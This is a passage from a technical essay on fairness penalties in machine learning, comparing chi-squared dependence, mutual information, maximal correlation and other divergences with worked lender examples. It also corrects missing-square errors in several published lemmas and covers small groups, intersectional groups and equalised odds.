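The maximal correlation ρ ranges from 0, when the output and the group are independent, to 1, when some non-constant function of the output exactly matches some function of the group. In the example, ρ is 1 because the squared score determines the group.

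Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, chose maximal correlation as a fairness measure because it applies to continuous attributes, such as age or financial status, without requiring the developer to split them into groups at arbitrary thresholds. Maximal correlation is hard to compute directly in most cases, so they penalise an upper bound on it, which they relate to f-divergences.

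For a yes-or-no decision there is nothing to search for. Any function of a variable with two values is just a rescaling of it, and with two groups the same is true of the group. Maximal correlation is then the absolute value of the ordinary correlation, which for the lender is

ρ = Δ √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))] = 0.20 × 0.3 / 0.4996 = 0.120

This is the square root of the lender's χ² of 0.0144. Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder, in *On Maximal Correlation, Mutual Information and Data Privacy*, give the general rule that ρ² = χ² whenever at least one of the two variables has only two values. So the identity also holds for a yes-or-no decision with any number of groups.

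Lemma 2 of Lowy and colleagues, however, is missing a square. It gives ρ ≤ χ², with equality for two groups, but should give ρ² ≤ χ². The printed inequality is false for every two-by-two table unless χ² is 0 or 1. For the lender, it would mean that 0.120 ≤ 0.0144.

### Where the square went missing

The error comes from Lemma 5, on which Lemma 2 depends. Arrange the numbers

P(ŷ, s) / √(P(ŷ)P(s))

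in a matrix Q, with a row for each outcome and a column for each group. *Singular values* measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and the largest singular value of Q is always 1. As Asoodeh and colleagues report, Witsenhausen showed in 1975 that the second largest is the maximal correlation.

Lowy and colleagues work with a different matrix, P = QᵀQ, and set ρ equal to its second largest eigenvalue. But the eigenvalues of QᵀQ are the squares of the singular values of Q. For the lender, Q has singular values of 1 and 0.120, and P has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.0144. The second eigenvalue of P is therefore ρ². The other half of Lemma 5 is correct: the eigenvalues of P add up to 1 + χ². Together, the corrected statements are

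ρ² = σ₂, χ² = σ₂ + σ₃ + … + σ_k

where σ₂, σ₃ and so on are the eigenvalues of P after the first, in decreasing order, and k is the number of groups. None of them is negative, so ρ² ≤ χ² follows immediately.

Lowy and colleagues credit the lemma to Mary and colleagues, who built their penalty on Witsenhausen's result. An earlier paper by Asoodeh and colleagues contains a similar slip. A footnote defines a singular value as an eigenvalue of T*T, leaving out the usual square root, and the paper then describes χ² as the sum of the singular values after the first and ρ as the second singular value. Under the footnote's definition, the description of χ² is right but that of ρ is wrong. The paper states the relation with the square a few lines earlier, but omits the square in a later proof.

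That later proof concerns a theorem that bounds maximal correlation by mutual information, π_min² ρ² ≤ 2I in nats. The theorem is true even though the proof fails, because a stronger inequality holds:

χ² ≤ 2I / π_min

The ratio t from Lemma 1 is at most 1/π_min, because a decision-group pair is no more likely than the decision itself. For all t up to that limit, (t − 1)² ≤ (2/π_min)(t ln t − t + 1). Averaging both sides over the distribution that would hold if decision and group were independent gives χ² ≤ 2I/π_min.

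This doesn't affect training with the ERMI penalty, which is zero at independence with or without the square, but it does affect any guarantee based on the penalty's final value. A developer with χ² = 0.01 who relied on Lemma 2 would conclude that the maximal correlation is at most 0.01, when it could be as high as 0.1.

### Ordering the measures

The correct relations are

ρ² ≤ χ² and I ≤ ln(1 + χ²) ≤ χ²

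Chi-squared dependence is at the top of both chains, so a small χ² makes the others small. The first inequality is strict only if there are at least three groups and three outcomes. For example, if each of three groups receives a different letter grade, ρ is 1 and χ² is 2. In general, χ² is at most rρ², where r is one less than the number of groups or the number of outcomes, whichever is smaller.

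Maximal correlation leads to a slightly better guarantee than χ² when the penalty applies to a score R with many values. Any function of a decision based on R is also a function of R, so the decision's maximal correlation with the group is at most that of the score. For the decision ρ² equals χ², and therefore

Δ ≤ ρ(R; S) √[q(1 − q)(1/π_i + 1/π_j)]

The bound is linear in ρ, so halving the maximal correlation halves the permitted gap. Halving χ² only divides it by √2.

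Lei and colleagues prove a valid bound, but it is looser than necessary because it misses some of this benefit. They bound how far a penalised model's selection rates, averaged over groups, can be from the share of positive labels in the majority group. If training keeps ρ below a small ε, their bound is proportional to √(rε). It could be proportional to √r · ε, because ρ² is the quantity on the scale of χ². For a yes-or-no decision with ε = 0.12, this would replace 0.35 with 0.12, multiplied by the same factor.

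### A benefit that only a small group receives

The measures can take very different values. Suppose 1% of people receive some benefit, and they are exactly the members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. The selection rates are 100% and 0%, so the gap is 1, the largest possible. Since π and q are both 0.01, χ² and ρ are also 1.

The mutual information is only 0.056 nats. It cannot exceed the entropy of group membership, which is low for a 1% group because guessing "not a member" is right 99% of the time. The cap of 0.1 in Zamani and colleagues' numerical examples would allow this allocation, whether the unit is nats or bits. Kamishima and colleagues' version of the penalty divides by the entropies, so it would equal 1 and reveal the problem.

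χ² is large here because the benefit is as rare as the group, but it does not protect small groups in general. If a lender refuses everyone in a 1% group and approves half of everyone else, the gap is 0.5 and χ² is 0.0099. The factor π(1 − π) in the identity makes the penalty small for any small group, and only a rare or nearly universal decision offsets this factor.

### Total variation, Hellinger, Jensen-Shannon and reverse Kullback-Leibler

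The f-FERM method of Baharlouei and colleagues can use any of six divergences as the penalty: the five in the first section's table and the *reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence*, with f(t) = −ln t, which averages the divergence of the overall decisions from each group's decisions instead of the other way round. All six bound the demographic parity gap. In the table, D is the value of the penalty and W is 1/π_i + 1/π_j. The last column applies each penalty to the benefit that only the 1% group receives.

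| Penalty | Bound on Δ | Lender's penalty | Lender's bound | Penalty for the 1% benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | ½√(DW) | 0.0144 | 0.200 | 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler | √(DW/2) | 0.0074 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
| Reverse Kullback-Leibler | √(DW/2) | 0.0078 | 0.208 | infinite |
| Squared Hellinger | √(DW) | 0.0038 | 0.205 | 0.028 |
| Jensen-Shannon | √(DW) | 0.0038 | 0.205 | 0.020 |
| Total variation | DW/2 | 0.036 | 0.200 | 0.020 |

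The first five bounds have a square root, and their proofs differ only at the start. Each penalty is the average over groups of a divergence between each group's decisions and the overall decisions. The proofs start by showing that this divergence is at least a constant times (a_s − q)², then use the minimisation from the previous section.

For the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, the constant is 2, because Pinsker's inequality holds for either order of the two distributions. For squared Hellinger it is 1, by Cauchy-Schwarz. The Jensen-Shannon divergence in f-FERM is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. Each distribution is half as far from the midpoint as from the other distribution, so Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound of (a_s − q)²/2 for each divergence and (a_s − q)² for the sum. Many texts define the Jensen-Shannon divergence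 as half of this sum, which makes the bound √(2DW).

The five bounds are so similar because, near independence, any f-divergence with a smooth f is approximately f″(1)/2 times χ². The factor is ½ for both Kullback-Leibler divergences and ¼ for squared Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon. For the lender, whose χ² is 0.0144, the approximation gives 0.0072 for the first pair (the actual values are 0.0074 to 0.0078) and 0.0036 for the second (the actual value is 0.0038). The penalty weight λ therefore does not carry over between divergences. A developer who switches from chi-squared to squared Hellinger without changing λ cuts the penalty to about a quarter, so comparing the two at equal λ would be misleading.

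The divergences differ more further from independence. The reverse Kullback-Leibler penalty is infinite if a group's selection rate is exactly zero and the overall rate is not, but it grows only logarithmically as the group's rate approaches zero, so it protects less against excluding a group than the infinite value suggests. If a lender approves half of all applicants but only one in a million from a group that makes up 1% of applicants, the penalty is about 0.06.

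Total variation is different because its bound is linear. The penalty D is the average of |a_s − q| over groups, weighted by share. The weighted deviations above and below the overall rate balance, so each side accounts for half of D. Group i can then be at most D/(2π_i) above the overall rate and group j at most D/(2π_j) below it, and adding the two gives DW/2. With two groups the penalty is exactly 2π(1 − π)Δ, so it determines the gap, as χ² does, but the developer doesn't need to know q.

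The advantage is larger for representations. For the previous section's representation that reveals the group of one person in twenty, with two equal groups, the worst possible gap is 0.05. The mutual information bound is 0.26, and the χ² bound is 0.22, from a penalty of 0.05. The total variation penalty is 0.025, which gives a bound of 0.025 × 4 / 2 = 0.05. This bound equals the worst case because, for two groups, the penalty on a representation is 2π(1 − π) times the total variation distance between the groups, and that distance is the largest gap any classifier can produce. Judged by the guarantee alone, total variation would be the obvious choice. The choice is less clear in practice, because the penalty's kink at zero makes it harder to optimise and a developer also has to estimate it for a representation with many dimensions.

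### The propositions in f-FERM

Baharlouei and colleagues write that the divergences they list either include or bound the popular measures of fairness violation. The table above supports this for the parity gap, but the results on fairness violations in their appendix concern only chi-squared, apart from a remark that mutual information is the Kullback-Leibler case. Both upper bounds there contain a mistake.

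One proposition bounds maximal correlation by χ², as an immediate result of Lowy and colleagues' Lemma 2. Like the lemma, it omits the square on maximal correlation. The lender is a counterexample, with a maximal correlation of 0.120 and a χ² of 0.0144.

The other gives χ² as a bound on the demographic parity violation, supposedly an immediate result of Lemma 3. But the bound in Lemma 3 is √χ², not χ². The lender is again a counterexample, under every reading of "violation". The gap between the groups is 0.20, the largest distance from the overall rate is 0.18, and the difference in joint probability is 0.018. All three exceed χ², which is 0.0144.

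Both mistakes overstate the penalty's guarantee, because a positive number below 1 is smaller than its square root. For a penalty of 0.0001, the proposition would limit the parity violation to 0.0001. With two groups of equal size and an overall selection rate of one half, the actual gap is 0.01, a hundred times that limit.

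## Why the bound weakens for small groups

The lender described earlier refuses everyone in a group that makes up 1% of applicants (group B) and approves half of the others. Its demographic parity gap is 0.50, but its chi-squared dependence is only 0.0099. Its mutual information is 0.0069 nats, less than the 0.0074 nats of the lender in the worked example, whose gap was 0.20.

Mutual information is this low because it averages divergence over applicants. Group B's decisions diverge from the overall decisions by 0.683 nats, but the average multiplies this by 0.01, the group's share of applicants. Everyone else's decisions diverge by 0.00005 nats.

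A sharper inequality would not help much, since the Pinsker bound for this penalty and these shares is 0.59, close to the true gap.

A low penalty does not mean that training neglects the group, because the prediction error is also an average over applicants. Group B's share of applicants therefore multiplies both the accuracy the lender gains by treating the group differently and the resulting penalty. If the model can change group B's selection rate without changing anyone else's, the share cancels. At a fixed λ, group B's selection rate after training then depends on the errors within the group and on the overall selection rate, but not on the group's size. In most models the groups have parameters in common, so the share cancels only roughly. The problem arises when a developer relies on the penalty's value, for example by capping it or by stopping training once it falls below a target.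 A cap of 0.007 nats would allow this lender to refuse all of group B.

### Violations multiplied by group share

Some published fairness criteria have the same weakness, even though they take a maximum over groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, require that for every group

π_s · |a_s − q| ≤ γ

This criterion limits joint probabilities. The left side is the difference between the share of all applicants who are in group s and approved, and what that share would be if approval did not depend on group. For the excluded group it is 0.01 × 0.495, or about 0.005, so the lender meets the criterion at γ = 0.005. A group that makes up at most γ of all applicants can never violate the criterion.

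Most people think of the gap as conditional, a comparison of selection rates within groups, whatever their size. The conditional gap is the joint violation divided by the group's share of the population. If the joint violation is at most γ = 0.005, the selection rate of a 10% group can be 5 percentage points from the overall rate, and that of a 1% group can be 50 points from it. Lowy and colleagues note that the largest joint violation, which their Lemma 3 bounds, matches the definition by Kearns and colleagues. In such a guarantee, "worst-case" refers to the largest product of a group's share and its distance from the overall rate, and the group with that product may not be the one the lender treats worst.

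Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that "we are allowed to ignore a group" if it is a small enough fraction of the population, and write that estimation makes this necessary. With 100 applicants from group B and a true selection rate of 50%, the observed rate has a standard error of 0.05. Multiplying by the group's 1% share reduces the error to 0.0005. This is why they can prove that one sample estimates the product well for every group at once, however small. They also want to cover very large collections of groups, but no imperfect classifier could be fair to every conceivable group, since one such group consists of exactly the people it misclassified.

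These are good reasons when there are thousands of groups. If the list of groups is short and fixed in advance, a developer could instead limit the conditional gap and name the groups that are too small to check.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) leaves out the group's share when it describes the criterion of Kearns and colleagues. It presents the criterion as a limit on the plain difference in selection rates between people inside and outside each group. The lender would fail that version at any limit below 0.50.

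### Weighting groups equally

The simplest remedy is to give each of the k groups the same weight inside the penalty:

D = (1/k) Σ kl(a_s, ā)

where ā is the unweighted average of the k selection rates. This is the mutual information in an imaginary population whose groups are all the same size. Each share in the earlier bound becomes 1/k, so

Δ ≤ √(kD)

For the lender that excludes group B, the penalty rises from 0.0069 to 0.22 nats, and the bound on the gap is 0.66. With two groups, a penalty of 0.005 nats now guarantees a gap of at most 0.10, whatever their sizes. At a given λ, the penalty pushes on group B's rate about 50 times as strongly as before, because it no longer weights the group by its share, while the prediction error still does.

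Weighting the groups equally makes the penalty noisier, but it does not make the guarantee harder to check. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, 100 of them from group B, and its true selection rate is 50% in both groups. The observed rates will still differ by chance. This difference alone produces an average penalty of 0.00005 nats with the usual weights and 0.0013 nats with equal weights, about 25 times as much. But the penalty that guarantees a gap of at most 0.10 also rises by a factor of 25, from 0.0002 to 0.005 nats, so noise takes up about a quarter of the allowed penalty under either weighting.

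Equal weighting makes training less steady because optimisers usually work on small random batches of records. A batch of 256 has, on average, fewer than three applicants from group B, and 8% of batches have none. Each applicant from group B carries 99 times the weight of an applicant outside the group, so a few applicants can determine the direction of a training step.

### Penalising the largest divergence

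With many groups, even an equally weighted average can be small while one group fares badly, which is why k appears in the bound. A developer can replace the average with a maximum:

D = min over r of max over s of kl(a_s, r)

Here r is a reference rate, chosen to make the largest divergence as small as possible. By a standard result in information theory, this D equals the mutual information at whichever group shares make it largest. Those shares could be one half each for any two groups, so the bound for equal groups applies to every pair:

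Δ ≤ √(2D)

The bound does not include the groups' shares or the number of groups. For the lender that excludes group B, the best reference rate is 20%, the penalty is 0.223 nats and the bound is 0.67. Using the overall selection rate as the reference would be simpler, but it would raise the penalty to 0.683 nats and the bound above 1.

The maximum divergence across groups is more sensitive to noise than the average. If 20 groups of 100 people each have a true selection rate of 50%, the highest and lowest observed rates will typically differ by about 0.19. This gives a penalty of about 0.017 nats, more than three times the 0.005 nats that would guarantee a gap of at most 0.10. In training, the penalty's gradient also comes only from the groups with the largest divergence, so each step uses few records, and those groups can change from one step to the next.

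### Measures based on ratios

If a lender approves nobody from group B and 1% of other applicants, the gap in approval rates is only 0.01. The four-fifths rule uses the ratio of the two rates, which is 0 here, the worst possible result. Not all measures based on the largest ratio between probabilities detect this disparity.

One is the *Rényi mutual information of order infinity*:

D = ln max P(ŷ | s) / P(ŷ)

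where the maximum is over all outcomes and groups. Lowy and colleagues prove that Rényi mutual information never decreases as its order rises. This version is therefore at least as large as ordinary mutual information, which has order 1, and ln(1 + χ²), which has order 2. It also bounds the gap, because no group's approval or refusal rate can exceed e^D times the overall one. Adding the largest possible deviations above and below q gives Δ ≤ e^D − 1.

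*Maximal leakage* adds up the highest probability that any group has of each outcome, then takes the logarithm:

D = ln Σ max over s of P(ŷ | s)

For a yes-or-no decision, maximal leakage is the natural logarithm of the highest selection rate in any group plus the highest refusal rate in any group. This sum equals 1 + Δ, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest selection rates. Maximal leakage is therefore ln(1 + Δ), which determines the gap exactly for any number of groups of any size.

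Both measures capture only outcomes that are unusually common in a group, not those that are unusually rare. When the lender approves 1% of everyone else, group B's refusal rate is 100% against an overall rate of about 99%, so both measures are about 0.01. The ratio of group B's approval rate to the overall rate is zero, but this has no effect because both measures use only the largest ratio.

*Differential fairness* is two-sided. Foulds and colleagues introduced it in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018). It requires, for every outcome and every pair of groups,

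e^(−ε) ≤ P(ŷ | s) / P(ŷ | s′) ≤ e^ε

*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) describes this as the 80% rule applied to groups of any size, with a sliding scale instead of a fixed threshold. An ε of ln 1.25, or 0.223, guarantees that the lower selection rate is at least 80% of the higher. It also limits the gap to 0.11, because Δ ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

Differential fairness is stricter than the four-fifths rule because it also covers rejections. A university that admits 95% of one group and 80% of another passes the rule, but it rejects the second group at four times the rate of the first, so its ε is ln 4, or 1.39.

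The next table applies each measure to a lender that approves nobody from a 1% group.

| Measure | Limit on the gap | Value if others' rate is 50% | Value if others' rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | √[(D/2)(1/π_i + 1/π_j)] | 0.0069 | 0.0001 |
| Equally weighted mutual information | √(kD) | 0.216 | 0.0035 |
| Largest divergence | √(2D) | 0.223 | 0.0037 |
| Rényi, order infinity | e^D − 1 | 0.683 | 0.010 |
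| Maximal leakage | e^D − 1 (exact) | 0.405 | 0.010 |
| Differential fairness | (e^D − 1)/(e^D + 1) | infinite | infinite |

Estimates of maximal leakage and the order-infinity measure are about as noisy as the observed rates. For a group of 100 people with a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 0.05. Taking a maximum over more groups also biases the estimates upward.

The precision of a differential fairness estimate depends on the number of people with the rarer outcome. If a lender's true approval rate is 1% for everyone, a group of 100 has a 37% chance of having no approvals, which makes the estimated ε infinite even though the true rates are equal. A developer can avoid this by adding one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal to each group's count. But a group with no approvals then has an estimated rate of 1 in 102, close to everyone else's, so the measure can no longer detect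 exclusion. A hundred records are too few to distinguish a rate of 1% from zero. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness: The Variance of Bias* (2018), a follow-up by Foulds and colleagues, addresses this estimation problem.

### Intersecting attributes

Penalising the mutual information with each protected attribute separately can miss large gaps between groups defined by a combination of attributes. Kearns and colleagues give an example with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, in which a classifier accepts all black men and all white women and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so the mutual information between its decision and either attribute alone is zero. With the two attributes combined, the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the largest value possible for a yes-or-no decision.

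*INFOFAIR* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) treats all the protected attributes as one combined attribute and penalises its mutual information with the model's output. It proves that exact parity across the combined groups implies parity for any subset of the attributes. The same holds approximately when the penalty is small but not zero. Merging groups cannot increase mutual information. The selection rate of a merged group is also an average of the rates inside it, so the gap between two merged groups cannot exceed the largest gap between the original groups. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* reports a similar guarantee for differential fairness.

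Adding attributes makes the groups smaller and more numerous, with d yes-or-no attributes giving 2^d groups. Even if the groups are all the same size, the Pinsker bound becomes √(2^d · I), so each added attribute loosens it by a factor of √2. At a penalty of I = 0.01 nats, the bound is 0.14 for one attribute, 0.28 for three and 0.57 for five, and it exceeds 1 for seven. Real intersections are rarely equal in size, and the bound is even weaker for the smallest groups.

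Kearns and colleagues point out that the sample needed to estimate 2^d expectations to a given error grows only in proportion to d. This holds for joint probabilities, but not for selection rates within groups. With ten attributes and 10,000 records, an average group has about ten members, and a selection rate of 50% has a standard error of 0.16. Kearns and colleagues also prove that finding the worst violation among the groups is computationally as hard as a general learning problem that has no efficient solution in the worst case. They therefore use heuristics, with one algorithm training the classifier while another searches for the group with the largest share-weighted violation. On a data set about communities and crime, this approach worked for groups defined by linear rules over 18 protected attributes.

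Kang and colleagues tested their own method on COMPAS, which contains criminal-justice records, and on two census data sets, Adult and Dutch Census. They measured the average gap over all pairs of groups, counting each pair equally. They used a penalty weight of 0.1 throughout.

| Data set | Combined attributes | Average gap without penalty | Average gap with penalty | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
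| COMPAS | sex and race | 0.234 | 0.231 | 97.2% to 87.7% |
| Adult | sex and race | 0.083 | 0.082 | 83.0% to 81.8% |
| Dutch Census | sex and marital status | 0.172 | 0.128 | 83.2% to 81.9% |

For sex alone, the penalty reduced the gap by 23% to 43%. For the combined attributes, the reduction was under 2% on two of the three data sets. It was also about 1% for race on COMPAS and 2% for marital status on Dutch Census, the two cases in which Kang and colleagues remark on unusually uneven group sizes. This pattern would follow if a share-weighted penalty falls mainly when gaps between large groups close, while the average over pairs counts small groups just as much. But the penalty weight was small and Kang and colleagues did not vary group size on its own, so the results are only suggestive. An average over pairs can also hide one very large gap, so even the result on Dutch Census is weak evidence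 about the worst-off group.

They also ran the algorithm by Kearns and colleagues with its default settings. The average gap on Adult's combined groups rose from 0.083 to 0.215. The default settings may not suit this measure, so the rise is not necessarily due to the share in the criterion.

### The pull towards the majority's selection rate

Group size also affects the selection rate that the groups share once the gap has closed. Lei and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the most accurate classifier with no parity gap selects members of every group at the majority group's rate of positive labels.

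The lender from the worked example shows why. Suppose that 50% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, and that the lender can predict repayment perfectly. If it must approve the same share r of both groups, its lowest possible error rate is

0.9 · |r − 0.5| + 0.1 · |r − 0.3|

Lowering r from 50% towards 30% adds nine errors in group A for every one it removes in group B. The best choice is therefore r = 50%, at which the lender makes no errors in group A but gives 20% of group B loans that they will not repay. In general, the best common rate is the median of the groups' rates, weighted by their shares of the population. If one group makes up more than half the population, the best common rate is that group's own rate.

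The theorem assumes that the applicant's features and group fully determine the label, that training minimises the number of errors, and that the model can represent any decision rule. If the majority's share is ½ + δ and the parity violation, summed over groups and outcomes, is at most ε, then every group's selection rate is within (½ + 1/(4δ))ε of the majority's rate of positive labels. Lei and colleagues extend the result to labels that the features do not determine, provided the link between features and label is the same, or nearly the same, in every group. They could not check this condition on their data because it has too many features. The result does not apply to equalised odds, and Lei and colleagues leave other losses to future work. If the error in the formula above were squared, the best common rate would be the weighted average, 48%, which a large majority also dominates.

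For mutual information, chi-squared dependence and maximal correlation, the theorem limits only the average distance between each group's rate and the majority's, weighted by group share. A group with a 1% share can add at most 0.01 to that average, so a model can meet the bound and still exclude the group.

Lei and colleagues ran experiments in which one group made up 80% of the data. The table shows how often a logistic regression gave a positive prediction with no penalty, with a penalty on maximal correlation, and with their proposed remedy added. A positive prediction means reoffending on COMPAS and a high income on Adult.

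| Data set and method | Majority | Minority | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no penalty | 53.0% | 25.5% | 67.5% |
| COMPAS, penalty | 51.9% | 49.8% | 66.4% |
| COMPAS, penalty and remedy | 40.7% | 39.0% | 65.4% |
| Adult, no penalty | 32.5% | 11.9% | 82.0% |
| Adult, penalty | 32.1% | 30.2% | 80.6% |
| Adult, penalty and remedy | 23.8% | 21.7% | 80.1% |

On both data sets, the penalty moved the minority's rate by 18 to 24 percentage points and the majority's by about one. Whether this helps the minority depends on what the model predicts. On Adult, it predicted a high income for many more women. On COMPAS, where the minority in this sample was white, it predicted reoffending for twice as many white people. In a third test, on celebrity photographs, the model predicted sex, and the protected attribute was hair color. With a penalty on mutual information, it labeled 98.8% of the non-blond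 minority as female, up from 57.3%, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

The remedy, which Lei and colleagues call SA-DRO, trains the model for the least favourable group shares within a set distance of the true ones. When errors concentrate in the minority, its weight in the loss rises. If the shares could vary without limit, the lender in the example would minimise the larger of the two groups' error rates and choose r = 40%, halfway between the two groups. The selection rates in the table moved close to the midpoints, 39% on COMPAS and 22% on Adult. The lender's overall error rate would rise from 2% to 10%, but in the experiments the remedy lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

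SA-DRO changes the common rate more than it changes the gap. In the table, the remaining gap shrank slightly on COMPAS and grew slightly on Adult. A developer who wants a guarantee for a small group therefore still needs one of the reweighted measures.

The pull towards the majority can also give a minority a reason to opt out of shared training. Lei and colleagues split Adult among four simulated organisations that trained one model together without pooling their records. Women made up 80% of the data at the first organisation and 20% at the others. With a parity penalty, the shared model was 74.8% accurate at the first organisation, compared with 79.0% for a penalised model trained only on that organisation's data. SA-DRO raised the shared model's accuracy at the first organisation to 79.3%, while the other three lost only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy.

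## Bounds for equal opportunity and equalised odds

A model can have exactly equal selection rates and still have large gaps among people with the same true label. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 600 would repay in group A and 200 in group B. The lender can tell who would repay and approves 400 people from each group, starting with those who would repay.

| | Would repay | Approved of these | Would not repay | Approved of these |
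|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 400 (67%) | 400 | 0 (0%) |
| Group B | 200 | 200 (100%) | 800 | 200 (25%) |

Both groups have an approval rate of 40%, so the mutual information between decision and group is zero. But the *true positive rate*, the selection rate among people whose true label is positive, is 67% in group A and 100% in group B, so the equal opportunity gap is 0.33. The *false positive rate*, the selection rate among people whose true label is negative, differs by 0.25. The equalised odds gap is the larger of these two differences, so it is also 0.33.

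In this case the parity requirement created the gap. Without it, the lender would have approved exactly the 800 people who would repay, and both label-based gaps would have been zero. The requirement forces at least 400 errors, and the decisions in the table contain exactly 400.

Approving 40% of each group at random satisfies both criteria, but such decisions are not much use. A group's selection rate is the average of its true and false positive rates, weighted by how many of its members have each label. If group A had the same two rates as group B, the groups' selection rates would differ by the difference in their repayment rates (0.40) times the difference between group B's true and false positive rates (0.75), or 0.30. For the selection rates to be equal, at least one of group A's two rates must therefore differ from group B's by 0.30 or more. So when repayment rates differ widely between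 groups, a lender who distinguishes well between good and bad risks can achieve exact parity only with a large equalised odds gap.

### What a parity penalty leaves out

*Conditional mutual information* measures how strongly the decision depends on the group among people with the same label:

I(Ŷ; S | Y) = Σ P(y) I_y

Here I_y is the ordinary mutual information between decision and group, computed only among people with label y. The sum is zero exactly when equalised odds holds. It is linked to the parity penalty by an identity, which comes from splitting the information that Y and Ŷ jointly carry about the group in two ways:

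I(Ŷ; S) + I(Y; S | Ŷ) = I(Y; S) + I(Ŷ; S | Y)

For the lender in the table, this is 0 + 0.1657 = 0.0863 + 0.0794 nats. I(Y; S) depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. A parity penalty acts only on I(Ŷ; S). Once I(Ŷ; S) is zero, I(Ŷ; S | Y) equals I(Y; S | Ŷ) − I(Y; S), and the penalty does not keep this difference small. By contrast, a perfect predictor's decision equals the label, so I(Y; S | Ŷ) and I(Ŷ; S | Y) are both zero, but its parity penalty is 0.0863 nats and its parity gap is 0.40.

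The remedy is to penalise I(Ŷ; S | Y) directly. *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information* (2020) already offered a normalised penalty for each fairness criterion, conditional or unconditional.

### The conditional bound

The bound on the parity gap holds in any population, including the one that contains only people with a positive label. In that population, group s has a share of p_s / P(Y = 1), where p_s is the share of the *whole* population that is both in group s and truly positive. The difference in true positive rates between groups i and j is therefore at most

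√[(P(Y = 1) I₁ / 2)(1/p_i + 1/p_j)]

The product P(Y = 1) I₁ is one term of the sum that defines I(Ŷ; S | Y), and the other terms cannot be negative. Replacing the product with the whole sum gives

|TPR_i − TPR_j| ≤ √[(I(Ŷ; S | Y)/2)(1/p_i + 1/p_j)]

The same bound holds for false positive rates if p_s is the share of people who are in group s and truly negative. A bound on the equalised odds gap has to cover both labels, so the combinations of group and label with the fewest people determine it.

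These combinations can be much smaller than the groups. Suppose a lender has 9,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, of whom 4,500 in group A and 100 in group B would repay. Those 100 people are 1% of the data. A conditional penalty of 0.01 nats then bounds the equal opportunity gap at 0.71, while a parity penalty of the same size would bound the parity gap at 0.24. The equal opportunity gap can come close to its bound. If the lender approves 75% of the applicants in group A who would repay and 10% of those in group B, and approves everyone else at the same rate in both groups, the conditional penalty is 0.0093 nats and the gap is 0.65.

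A rare label has the same effect even when the groups are equal in size. If a disease affects 2% of people in each of two equal groups, each group's patients make up 1% of the data. At 0.01 nats, the bound on the gap in detection rates is exactly 1, which is no restriction because the gap can't exceed 1 anyway.

### Penalising one label or all of them

A developer who cares only about equal opportunity can penalise I₁ alone. The bound then uses each group's share of the people with a positive label, and for the disease it is √(2I₁), or 0.14 at 0.01 nats. This bound is tighter at the same penalty value because the penalty over all labels multiplies I₁ by 0.02, so an I₁ of 0.01 nats adds only 0.0002 nats to it. At the same λ, penalising I₁ alone therefore penalises gaps in true positive rates 50 times as strongly.

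However, I₁ does not limit the gap in false positive rates. Suppose a lender approves everyone who would repay, as well as everyone in group A who would not, but rejects those in group B who would not. I₁ is then zero, but the false positive gap is 1. For equalised odds, a developer can penalise the sum of I₁ and I₀ instead of their weighted average. The sum limits both gaps, and a rare label does not weaken those limits.

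The right penalty for equal opportunity also depends on which label the data code as positive. Lowy and colleagues discuss a loan example in which the negative outcome is the advantaged one, as when a model predicts default. Equal opportunity then compares false positive rates, and a penalty on the people labeled 1 would protect applicants who default rather than those who repay.

### Conditional chi-squared dependence

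Lowy and colleagues define a conditional version of their ERMI penalty, which averages the chi-squared dependence within each label. The average is over all labels for equalised odds, or over a chosen set of favourable labels for equal opportunity. If that set has one label, the penalty is the chi-squared dependence among people with that label.

The bound for a yes-or-no decision carries over as well. With t as the overall true positive rate,

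|TPR_i − TPR_j| ≤ √[χ²(Ŷ; S | Y) t(1 − t)(1/p_i + 1/p_j)]

The table applies the bounds to the lender who approved 400 people from each group, whose true gap is 0.33.

| Penalty | Value, positive label only | Bound | Value, all labels | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.085 | 0.48 | 0.079 | 0.73 |
| Chi-squared | 0.111 | 0.33 | 0.104 | 0.51 |

With two groups, the chi-squared penalty on the positive label again determines the gap exactly. The bounds for all labels are looser because they have to hold even if the whole penalty comes from people who would repay. In fact, more than half of it comes from people who would not.

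Lowy and colleagues' own guarantee is Lemma 9. For each favourable label, they take the largest distance between any group's rate and the overall rate among people with that label. They then average these distances over the favourable labels and prove that

average distance ≤ √χ² / min P(s | y)

where χ² is the conditional penalty and the minimum is over groups and favourable labels. The proof applies their bound for demographic parity (Lemma 8) within each label, and then uses the fact that an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. Lemma 9 inherits the looseness of Lemma 8. With repayment as the only favourable label, the lender's distance is 0.25 and the bound is 1.33.

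A bigger problem for equalised odds is that the left-hand side is an average over labels, while the usual definition takes the worst label. When all labels count as favourable, the lender's violation under Lemma 9 is 0.20. If only 2% of people had a positive label, a distance of 0.50 among them and zero among everyone else would average to 0.01. Bounding the distance for a particular label y requires dividing the right-hand side by √P(y). This problem does not arise with a single favourable label, because there is nothing to average.

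Published results differ in the same way. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) lists the maximum of the two differences, their sum, and their root mean square. For the lender these are 0.33, 0.58 and 0.29, so "equalised odds" figures from different papers may not be comparable. The paper also notes that, with more than two labels, its root mean square covers only correct predictions and can miss differences in which wrong predictions each group gets. Conditional mutual information includes those differences.

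### Guarantees for representations

The data-processing inequality also holds within each label, so every classifier that sees only a representation Z satisfies

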